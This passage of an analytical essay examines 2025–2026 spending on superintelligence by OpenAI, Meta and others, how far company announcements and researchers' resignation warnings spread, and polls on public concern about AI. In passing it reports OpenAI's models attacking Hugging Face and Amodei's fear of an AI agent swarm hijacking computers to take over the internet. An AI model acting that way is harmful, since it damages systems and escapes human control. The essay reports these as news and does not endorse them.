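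By late 2026 a large part of Stargate was under contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of signed computing contracts by a small specialist tracker, puts Oracle's share of the Stargate deal at about $300 billion. This figure can't simply be subtracted from the original $500 billion or added to it, because the $500 billion was what Stargate's partners said they would spend on building, while the $300 billion is what OpenAI will pay Oracle for computing power. The same data center can appear in a builder's investment plan, a landlord's order book and a tenant's list of commitments, so adding up the headline figures can count it three times.

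In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a proposed site in Pike County, Ohio, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. It expected the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, by 2028. The chipmaker Nvidia had proposed to guarantee as much as $250 billion of the financing but cut this to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026). Nvidia would have to pay only if the borrower didn't. It had earlier signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which became a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

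Meta's capital spending is the most reliable of the large figures. It spent $72.2 billion in 2025, up from $39.2 billion in 2024. Not all of that was for superintelligence, since Meta also needs servers to run Instagram and sell advertisements, and it does not publish the split. In January 2026, Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year and attributed the growth to Meta Superintelligence Labs and its core business. By October, it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

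Those sums had begun to strain even Meta's finances. Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and equipment purchases, was $43.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative $2.1 billion. Long-term debt more than doubled during 2025, to $58.7 billion, and reached $83.7 billion by the middle of 2026, according to the company's second-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

Zuckerberg made his pledge to spend $600 billion in the United States at a White House dinner on September 4, 2025, when Trump went around the table asking technology executives how much they were investing. The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), an official transcript, records his answer as "I don't know—at least $600 billion through '28 in the U.S." Tim Cook of Apple also said $600 billion. Afterwards, a microphone that Zuckerberg evidently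 thought was off picked up his apology to Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with."

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later explained that $600 billion was "the total envelope" of the company's US plans through 2028, including business operations as well as data centers (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Meta formally repeated the pledge that November, in an announcement that Engadget's *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US* called light on specifics. Meta's actual capital spending for 2025 and its forecast for 2026 total a little over $210 billion worldwide. If the count began in January 2025, Meta would need to spend nearly $200 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 to reach $600 billion through construction and equipment alone. Including ordinary running costs makes the target much easier to hit and much less informative.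 Some of the plans are concrete, however, such as the expansion of a single Meta site to 5 gigawatts, announced in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

OpenAI gave the largest figure. In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion. The figure in a July presentation was higher, at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Another July estimate was $750 billion to 2030 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*).

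OpenAI's $600 billion and $1.4 trillion figures cover different periods, so they aren't necessarily competing estimates of the same thing. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion would come to $875 billion in the first five, close to the July presentation's figure if that also runs to 2030. This is only a rough check, because spending of this kind usually starts low and climbs. OpenAI may have cut some of its plans over the winter and later restored part of them, but the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show that it dropped more than half.

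AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts by mid-November 2026, about half of Altman's original figure. That total takes contracts at face value, including the maximum for deals that promise only "up to" some amount. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms because OpenAI does not file public accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spending it could cancel. Anthropic, whose planned share sale required it to disclose more, had signed $671.5 billion in contracts, of which AIStockWire classed $441.7 billion as non-cancelable. Anthropic could still leave its largest minimum-spending deals if a supplier seriously broke the contract.

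### $1.4 trillion per household

The $1.4 trillion comes to roughly $10,500 for each of the about 133 million households in the United States, or about $1,300 a year over the eight years Altman mentioned. The contracts that AIStockWire counted come to about $5,500 per household.

The planned spending would buy every household in the country a used car. That is large enough to affect electricity supply, stock markets and the price of computer chips, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

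The money is supposed to come from customers, investors and lenders, many of them outside the United States, not from each household paying $10,500. In the post where he gave the spending figure, Altman denied that OpenAI wanted government guarantees for its data centers. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn through $278 billion in cash. That is far less than it plans to spend on compute, which implies that it expects customers to cover most of the bill. The money would pay for buildings, chips and wages.

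Some households may bear part of the cost indirectly, through higher electricity prices or, if the projects fail, through losses in pension funds that own the companies' shares. An average can't show which households those are or how anyone feels about the spending. A person who finds $10,500 shocking may be reacting to the thought of having to pay it, even though households won't be billed for it.

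### What became of Meta's lab

Meta started its lab to recover from the lukewarm reception of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Zuckerberg called Wang for advice, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the two men's account of what followed. Two days after the call, Wang sent a long memo arguing that Meta needed a small number of exceptional people more than a large staff. Zuckerberg was already unhappy with Llama's direction and was prepared to rebuild the team from scratch.

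The new team did not put Meta in the lead that year. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the company as racing to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By then Meta had already decided on its next round of spending. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview, Zuckerberg recalled those discussions. "We haven't seen the models yet," he said, but Meta was about to write a check for "$100 billion, $200 billion". He had asked Wang whether it was going to work. At an executive gathering in Hawaii, Li took Wang aside several times to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

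Meta's job cuts in May 2026 affected about 8,000 employees. On September 8, the company released Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States. It became the most popular free app in Apple's store and was downloaded more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model, followed on October 12. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg describing both as milestones "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

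Wang said he used his Muse to buy obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg used his to watch him through cameras in his gym and coach him in mixed martial arts between rounds. Both uses are impressive for software, and the coaching requires analyzing video in well under a minute, but they are far short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The lab had produced a popular product and, by Meta's own account, a competitive model, which was a much better result than Li had feared.

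Zuckerberg's original memo expressed no unease about superintelligence. In November 2026, however, Wang, whose recruitment had done much to focus coverage of superintelligence on money, warned that the industry needed to fundamentally rethink how it develops advanced systems, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

### A race, a bubble or a sign of belief

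Journalists covering the pay offers usually compared them to sports. Axios likened Zuckerberg to the general manager of a football team trying to reach the Super Bowl, and quoted a Microsoft research chief who had compared the price of a top AI expert with that of a quarterback prospect. The comparison makes the sums easy to understand. It also makes them seem less sinister, because fans may complain about a quarterback's pay but don't generally fear what will happen if the team wins.

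At the White House dinner, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" in the AI race. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the industry was building infrastructure ten times the size of the Apollo program. A bigger number was better in that setting, which may be why Zuckerberg worried that he had given the wrong one.

Others saw signs of a bubble. Tech Times stressed "circular financing", in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's sales depend on its own money. Hess noted concern that OpenAI's investments were too large. Witman wrote that investors had reacted nervously each time Meta raised its spending plans. Readers persuaded by this coverage might worry more about their pensions than about AI escaping human control. They might even find a loss of control less plausible, since a bubble implies that the technology will disappoint.

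Zuckerberg, by contrast, said the spending followed from a serious belief about timing. He told an interviewer in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was to prepare for superintelligence in five years and find it possible in three. The argument is coherent, and the $72 billion might lead someone who had dismissed his letter as marketing to take it more seriously. But the spending is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because more computing power also improves Meta's advertising, and a company that only feared its rivals would build much the same data centers. Anthropic's contracts were nearly as large as OpenAI's, though Amodei avoided the word "superintelligence" and was arguing for a slower pace.

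Fortune and Axios compared star researchers' pay with that of other highly paid people, either Meta's ordinary scientists or professional athletes. Comparing Deitke's package with a nurse's salary would have made the story about inequality, a subject that became more relevant when Meta cut jobs in the same year that it nearly doubled its capital spending.

The public's reaction to all this is much harder to establish. Mediaite's *‘It’s Embarrassing’* described a wave of mockery after Zuckerberg's remark to Trump, but people were mocking him for seeming to pick a number to please the president. They can find that funny without being alarmed by the $600 billion, or even believing the figure. The downloads of Muse show that many people were willing to hand personal tasks to a product of the superintelligence lab, although those who install a new AI agent in its first two weeks are hardly typical.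 Meta's shares rose more than 5% after its October results, but that reflects the views of investors rather than the general public.

This evidence is thin, and none of it isolates the effect of the money on public unease. Only an experiment that told some people about the sums involved and not others could do that. Opposition to data centers doesn't show the effect either, because residents who fight one may be worried about noise, water or their electricity bills.

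## How far the companies' talk and the warnings each reached

Nobody can count how many people heard in 2025 that companies were building superintelligence, or determine who told them. The available substitutes are searches for the word "superintelligence", its use in the news, the circulation of the advocates' main texts, and view counts on posts on the social network X. These measure different things, and the search figures became much harder to interpret after President Trump adopted the word in September 2026.

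### Searches and news

By the summer of 2025, Bloomberg was calling "superintelligence" Silicon Valley's new favorite AI buzzword. The article, which Parekh quotes, attributed the new goal to "industry leaders." MIT Technology Review put the word on its list of the year's AI terms. These are technology journalists' judgments about what technology companies were saying, so they are good evidence that the companies spread the word within their industry, but weaker evidence that it spread further.

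In at least one case, the word spread further. Six days after Zuckerberg published his letter, *Superintelligence, WTF* responded to a set of short articles in the Free Press headlined "Mark Zuckerberg Says 'Superintelligence' Is Imminent. What Is It?" Its author, a blogger, looked the word up in Google's book data out of curiosity and called the whole subject a "time-sink". Anyone counting lookups would have recorded him as an interested member of the public, with no way of knowing that he was unimpressed.

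Google Trends, the usual source for claims about search interest, shows relative interest rather than the number of people searching. It divides each week's searches for a term by all searches in the same place that week, then gives the highest week in the chosen period a score of 100 and scales the others to match. As an invented example, if 20 of every ten million searches were for "superintelligence" in an ordinary week, 50 in the week of Altman's essay and 200 in the week of a campaigners' petition, the scores would be 10, 25 and 100. If a later event pushed one week to 2,000, a new chart covering the whole period would score those weeks 1, 3 and 10, even though the 2025 searches were the same. Someone who saw only the second chart might conclude that neither the company nor the campaigners had attracted much notice.

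A high search score isn't evidence of fear either, because people also look up words they have just heard and don't understand, or search for help with homework or with buying shares.

The search figures in Exploding Topics' *Ai superintelligence*, a page on a site that tracks rising search terms, are too coarse to show whether people were responding to the companies or the advocates. Weekly data could in principle show this, because the events of 2025 were far enough apart. Altman's essay came out on June 10 and Zuckerberg's letter on July 30, while the advocates' two biggest efforts came in September and October. The page reports 3,233% growth in searches for the phrase and a volume of only 2,900, which implies that searches started below 100. The site first picked up the phrase on March 20, 2025, before any of those four events. Altman's January post about aiming for superintelligence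 may have contributed, but a term with fewer than 100 searches can grow quickly for almost any reason.

The clearest jump in searches came in the fall of 2026, after a presidential order rather than a company announcement or an advocates' campaign. On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to "rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development". Two weeks later, US searches for "super intelligence" had tripled but searches elsewhere had not risen, according to Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*. This suggests that the order caused the rise. Jacob Coxon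 had resigned from Anthropic three weeks before the order, but his resignation was also big news in Britain, so if it had caused the rise, searches would probably have risen there too.

Searches for "super intelligence" tripled but were still well behind those for "artificial intelligence." At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reported that CNN's Harry Enten had found "artificial intelligence" leading in all 50 states over the previous month.

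The order also made later counts of the word unreliable. It directs federal agencies to use the new term in their communications, reports and websites where the law allows, so "super intelligence" on a government page may now mean ordinary software. In November Trump scolded the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence", and news stories about that quarrel repeat his preferred phrase even though they aren't about machines that surpass people.

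The most useful evidence on news coverage is from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes research from that year in which nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If newsrooms still cover AI this way, a company that announces a superintelligence lab is more likely to get coverage than a campaigner who objects to it, though that coverage can be hostile.

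Researchers probably did less to spread the word "superintelligence". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a review of that year's arguments about extinction, reports that researchers prefer terms such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI" in technical papers because these emphasize measurable abilities. The review is itself skeptical of talk about runaway machines. The 2026 DeepMind paper that defined artificial superintelligence is an exception. Most people who came across the word in 2025 probably got it from a company, a campaigner or a journalist quoting one of them.

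### The advocates' campaigns of 2025

"AI 2027" appeared online in April 2025, two months before Altman's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and four co-writers described month by month how a fictional company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it. A count of readers would include him as just one, though he was in a much better position than most to act on what he read.

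In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes its argument. The book made the New York Times best-seller list, which a nonfiction title can do by selling several thousand copies in a week. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, thought that unforeseeable contingencies "deeply handicap" the writers in supporting their claims. The reviewers felt qualified to judge only the claims about why people underestimate disasters, which the book illustrates with Chernobyl and the Titanic.

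The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, followed in October with the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, though signing takes only a minute and most of them presumably agreed already. Signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, an unusual combination that gave newspapers a reason to cover the statement.

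Many people say they fear AI, but far fewer act on that fear. On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office past the offices of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organizers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, according to SmarterArticles' essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

All three texts depend on what the companies had said. "AI 2027" quotes Altman's January remark about superintelligence "in the true sense of the word" as a reason to take its scenario seriously. The Statement says that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. *The Problem*, a shorter introduction that MIRI wrote separately from its book, opens with "the stated goal of the world's leading AI companies", which it describes as AI that can do anything a human can,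 from theoretical physics to social life. MIRI put that text on its website in February 2025, so it was using the companies' ambitions as a premise well before Altman's essay or Zuckerberg's letter.

The advocates need that premise. The argument that superintelligence would probably kill everyone is a philosophical puzzle if nobody is trying to build it, and people mostly treated it that way when Bostrom's book came out. The argument becomes urgent once several of the richest companies in the world say that they are trying. The warnings also give the companies' announcements more force, though not in a way the companies would want, since a reader who knows the argument will find a letter like Zuckerberg's more disturbing than a reader who doesn't.

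This makes it hard to divide responsibility for any alarm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's announcement alone would worry 2 people in 100 and an advocate's warning alone would worry 4. If the two effects were independent, hearing both would worry about 6. But if the announcement makes the warning credible, hearing both might worry 12. The 6 additional people would worry only if they heard both, so each side could fairly claim or deny responsibility for their alarm.

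### Warnings from inside the companies

An employee's warning can confirm a company's ambition to build superintelligence and object to it at the same time. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignations that researchers announced on X. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon resigned from Anthropic seven months later.

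| Resignation | Date | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | 104 million within a day, 142 million in about 36 hours, 169 million within five days |

Reported view counts for Coxon's post rose from 104 million on September 9 (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*) to 142 million soon afterwards (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*) and 169 million on September 13 (the blogger paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Coxon's post had well over a hundred times as many views as Sharma's had at about the same age. It also had about 28 times as many as Leike's, which had been online for more than two years.

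The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came in July 2026, between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Its statement says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that this could push AI's abilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It never uses the word "superintelligence". The 1,171 signatories include Amodei, Leike (who by then worked at Anthropic) and the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab. Some signatories added comments much more alarming than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive.

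The letter had far more authority than any single resignation, and it came within weeks of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face. Lichtenberg still groups it with the earlier warnings that never had an effect like Coxon's.

### September 2026

By the time Coxon's warning about self-improving superintelligence appeared on X on September 8, people who followed AI had spent the day reading about what a company's next model could do. In the early hours, news had spread that an unreleased OpenAI model had coordinated 10,000 agents for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids. Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, explains that the first reports overstated the result and that the full problem was still open.

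Coxon posted his thread that evening, California time. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview-based story 18 minutes earlier, and three accounts that specialize in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo, who reasonably treats this as an ordinary press embargo. Coxon was 27 and had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Reports of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, and critics emphasized how short it was.

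Coxon's warning drew partly on a philosopher's work, as well as on his own experience as an insider. He had come across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026).

Colleagues answered within hours. The next morning, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate not derived from any measurement. Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account, one calling it "broadly accurate".

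By Wednesday afternoon, politicians of both parties had joined in. Axios quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy describing "a blind race to build a death machine first" and the Republican Ted Cruz, a strong supporter of beating China in AI, calling the risks "dangerous and frightening". Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced their planned bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, but Coxon gave them a much larger audience for it.

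Amodei published his essay on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Now he wanted outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement among governments worldwide.

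Coxon had gone further and written that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Karpf noted that week that Altman and Musk had both responded favorably to the essay. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct. The leaders of four competing AI developers now publicly favored a slower pace, though Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators was the only one that anyone could check soon.

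Others disagreed with the extinction warnings. When asked on September 11 whether extinction concerned him, Trump said his only concern was failing to "win AI", and he later called such fears a hoax. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) summarizes a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind described the warnings as vague. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI's abilities, took a middle position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed but had gone beyond his expertise on other points, and he told readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030.

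### Why Coxon's post spread

Lichtenberg's first explanation for the difference in reach is that Coxon was addressing people who already resented the industry. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, ChatGPT was still new and astonishing, and data centers were not yet a political issue. Three separate trackers found that opinion on data centers shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centers, had moved to pause or restrict them.

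Coxon's opening post suited such an audience. It says that neither company is acting responsibly, and someone angry about an electricity bill can agree with that without having an opinion on superintelligence. Axios writes that the backlash until then had mostly concerned jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers.

However, public hostility to AI doesn't explain how the three resignations ranked by reach. If it were the main cause, Sharma should have reached more people than Leike, because the public was more hostile in early 2026 than in 2024, yet he reached about a sixth as many. Lichtenberg points out that Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so he may have been slightly too early. But the employees' letter came out in July, well after opinion had turned and during the uproar over Hugging Face, and it had far less effect than Coxon did. A hostile audience may have been necessary,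 but something else must explain Coxon's greater effect in September.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a fear publicly, others find it a little more plausible and some of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to still more people. Repetition makes more people believe the claim, even if nobody has added any evidence. A true claim can spread this way just as well as a false one, so the size of a cascade is not a reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

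The related idea of an information cascade shows how little evidence such agreement may contain. Suppose people with private hunches about whether a technology is dangerous announce their opinions one at a time. The first two say "dangerous". The third has a hunch that it is safe, but reasons that two hunches outweigh one and says "dangerous" as well. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up agreeing because of the first two hunches. If they had spoken in a different order, they might have agreed that the technology was safe.

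Some of what happened in September fits a cascade. A newspaper exclusive and a few accounts with many followers gave the thread an early push, and then its popularity became news. A cascade could also explain why such similar posts did so differently, because small accidents at the beginning can produce huge differences later. But the same explanation would have worked equally well if Leike's post had been the one to reach 169 million views, so the theory gave little reason to expect the actual result.

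paddo has a more specific explanation, which is that Coxon's colleagues publicly confirmed what he said, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once they see that others hold it too. The distinction matters for judging the evidence. A thousand strangers who repost a warning add nothing to it, but Hubinger had studied the problem at Anthropic and was reporting his own opinion, so his reply did add something. This account can be checked to some extent, because an hourly record of the views would show whether they jumped after Hubinger replied. It also has trouble with the July letter, in which more than a thousand colleagues, including several company leaders, had confirmed the danger at once. They had done so in the careful language of "tools" and "pacing". Hubinger wrote that "we really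 do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

Coxon's case involved bluntness, a hostile audience, an early push and the support of colleagues. With only three resignations to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

### What the view counts leave out

The figures of 100 million people in Fortune's story and 100 million accounts in Lichtenberg's appear to be counts of views. A view on X means that a post appeared on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and one person can add several views by seeing the same post again. The number of people was therefore certainly lower, possibly much lower.

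Likes, reposts and replies indicate readers' attention better than views do, though not necessarily their beliefs. The copy of the first post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows 791,000 likes, 164,000 reposts and 19,900 replies, or roughly one like for every 214 views and one repost for every thousand. Some of the replies were hostile, and mockery adds to a post's view count as much as agreement does. One hostile reply came from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion after six weeks in the job.

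Most of the thread's views also went to its first post, which contains the least about extinction. Coxon waited until his third post to write that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces that post with 24.1 million views, about a seventh of the first post's eventual total. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may come from different days and readers tend to drop out of any long thread. Still, most of the recorded views were of a post in which Coxon said he was resigning because two companies were racing to superintelligence. He was describing the companies' ambition there as much as warning about it, and Altman had said much the same about OpenAI's purpose a year earlier, without the accusation.

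Many people who never use X also heard about Coxon. He spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN and Laura Kuenssberg on the BBC, and told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Television viewers, whom X's view count does not include, heard the extinction claim directly, often with a presenter's worried questions. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out* (2026) brought the warning to readers of celebrity news.

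## Concern about AI before and after the summer of 2025

Tracking polls can help show whether people became more worried, which view counts can't. If the companies' talk about their ambitions alarmed people, concern should have risen more after June 2025, when Altman published his essay, than before it. June is a slightly blurry dividing line, because Altman had already written about aiming for superintelligence in January, the same month Trump announced Stargate. But such talk increased greatly from June, with the essay, the stories about Meta's pay offers and Zuckerberg's letter all appearing within eight weeks.

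### The jump of 2023

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
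| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in concern came in the eight months after December 2022. ChatGPT was new, and prominent researchers had begun to warn of human extinction from AI, so both could have contributed. The companies' open pursuit of superintelligence began almost two years later, too late to be a cause.

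The June 2025 survey is a nearly ideal baseline because interviewing began the day before Altman posted his essay. A year later, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen by 2 points. Opinion may not have changed, though, because the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points and the 2025 survey has one too.

Pew's question could miss some kinds of alarm, though. A person who was mildly worried in 2025 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The question is also about AI in daily life, and someone could be content with a chatbot at work but dread what OpenAI builds next.

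The flat total also hides opposite trends by age, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the more-concerned share rose from 39% in August 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 52% and then 47%. Young adults' concern rose by 8 points in the ten months before the essay and by another 8 in the year after it, so the rise began before the summer of 2025 and did not speed up afterwards.

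### Fear of extinction

The polling firm YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", a question much closer to superintelligence. It first published results in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and has repeated the question at irregular intervals.

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
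|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by about 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, when MarketingProfs reported a low of 36%. Most of the recovery came in the spring of 2025. YouGov (2025) found a 6-point rise between March and the end of June. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, which makes the margin on the difference nearly 6, so the rise is only just distinguishable from chance. The further 2-point rise by YouGov's spring 2026 survey is well within that margin.

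Altman's essay was less than three weeks old at the time of the June interviews, and Zuckerberg had not yet published his letter. Either the essay had a remarkably fast effect or the main cause was something else. Possible earlier causes include "AI 2027", published in April, and Amodei's May warning about unemployment. The same YouGov polling counts somewhat against Amodei's warning, because the share of workers worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI was 35% in June 2025, almost exactly what it had been in 2023 and 2024.

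Some answers to this question may reflect general unease about the future rather than a considered view about AI. In February 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology", without saying which, would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should logically have been worried about technology in general as about AI. The closeness of the two figures suggests that some respondents were expressing that general unease. The result is at least robust to small changes in the survey, since the total was again 46% in April 2023, when YouGov reworded the question, removed earlier questions that might have primed people and let them answer that extinction was impossible.

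### Harm in daily life

The largest rise in concern appears in two Quinnipiac University polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in "your day-to-day life". In the poll of April 3 to 7, 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% expected more good. In the poll of March 19 to 23, 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

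The published samples of 1,562 and 1,397 adults are large enough to show that the 11-point rise was real. For each poll, multiply the share expecting more harm by the share not expecting it, and divide by the sample size. Then add the two results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96, the standard multiplier for 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 1,562 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,397) ≈ 0.036

Treating both polls as simple random samples gives a margin of about 3.6 points on the change. That is too small, because pollsters weight their respondents to match the population, which makes the results less precise. This loss of precision is called the design effect. Quinnipiac's stated margin of 3.3 points for March 2026 includes it; a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.6. The stated April 2025 margin of 2.5 leaves it out. If weighting reduced both polls' precision by the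 same proportion, the margin on the change grows to about 4.5 points, and the true rise was probably between 6.5 and 15.5 points.

By the same calculation, optimism may not have fallen at all. The share expecting more good than harm dropped by 4 points, with a margin of error slightly above 4. The share with no opinion dropped by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, which is too much to put down to chance. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so its polls can't show how individuals changed their answers. But the simplest explanation is that many people who had been undecided about AI made up their minds during the year, mostly against it.

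Another Quinnipiac question comes closer to measuring people's reaction to the companies. According to Quinnipiac University's trend tables (2026), the share who said that the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who thought the developers did represent them stayed at 5%. This is what one would expect if AI's leaders had become better known but no more popular. The change could also have come from a dispute over a data center, or from seeing technology executives at the White House, even if respondents had read nothing about superintelligence.

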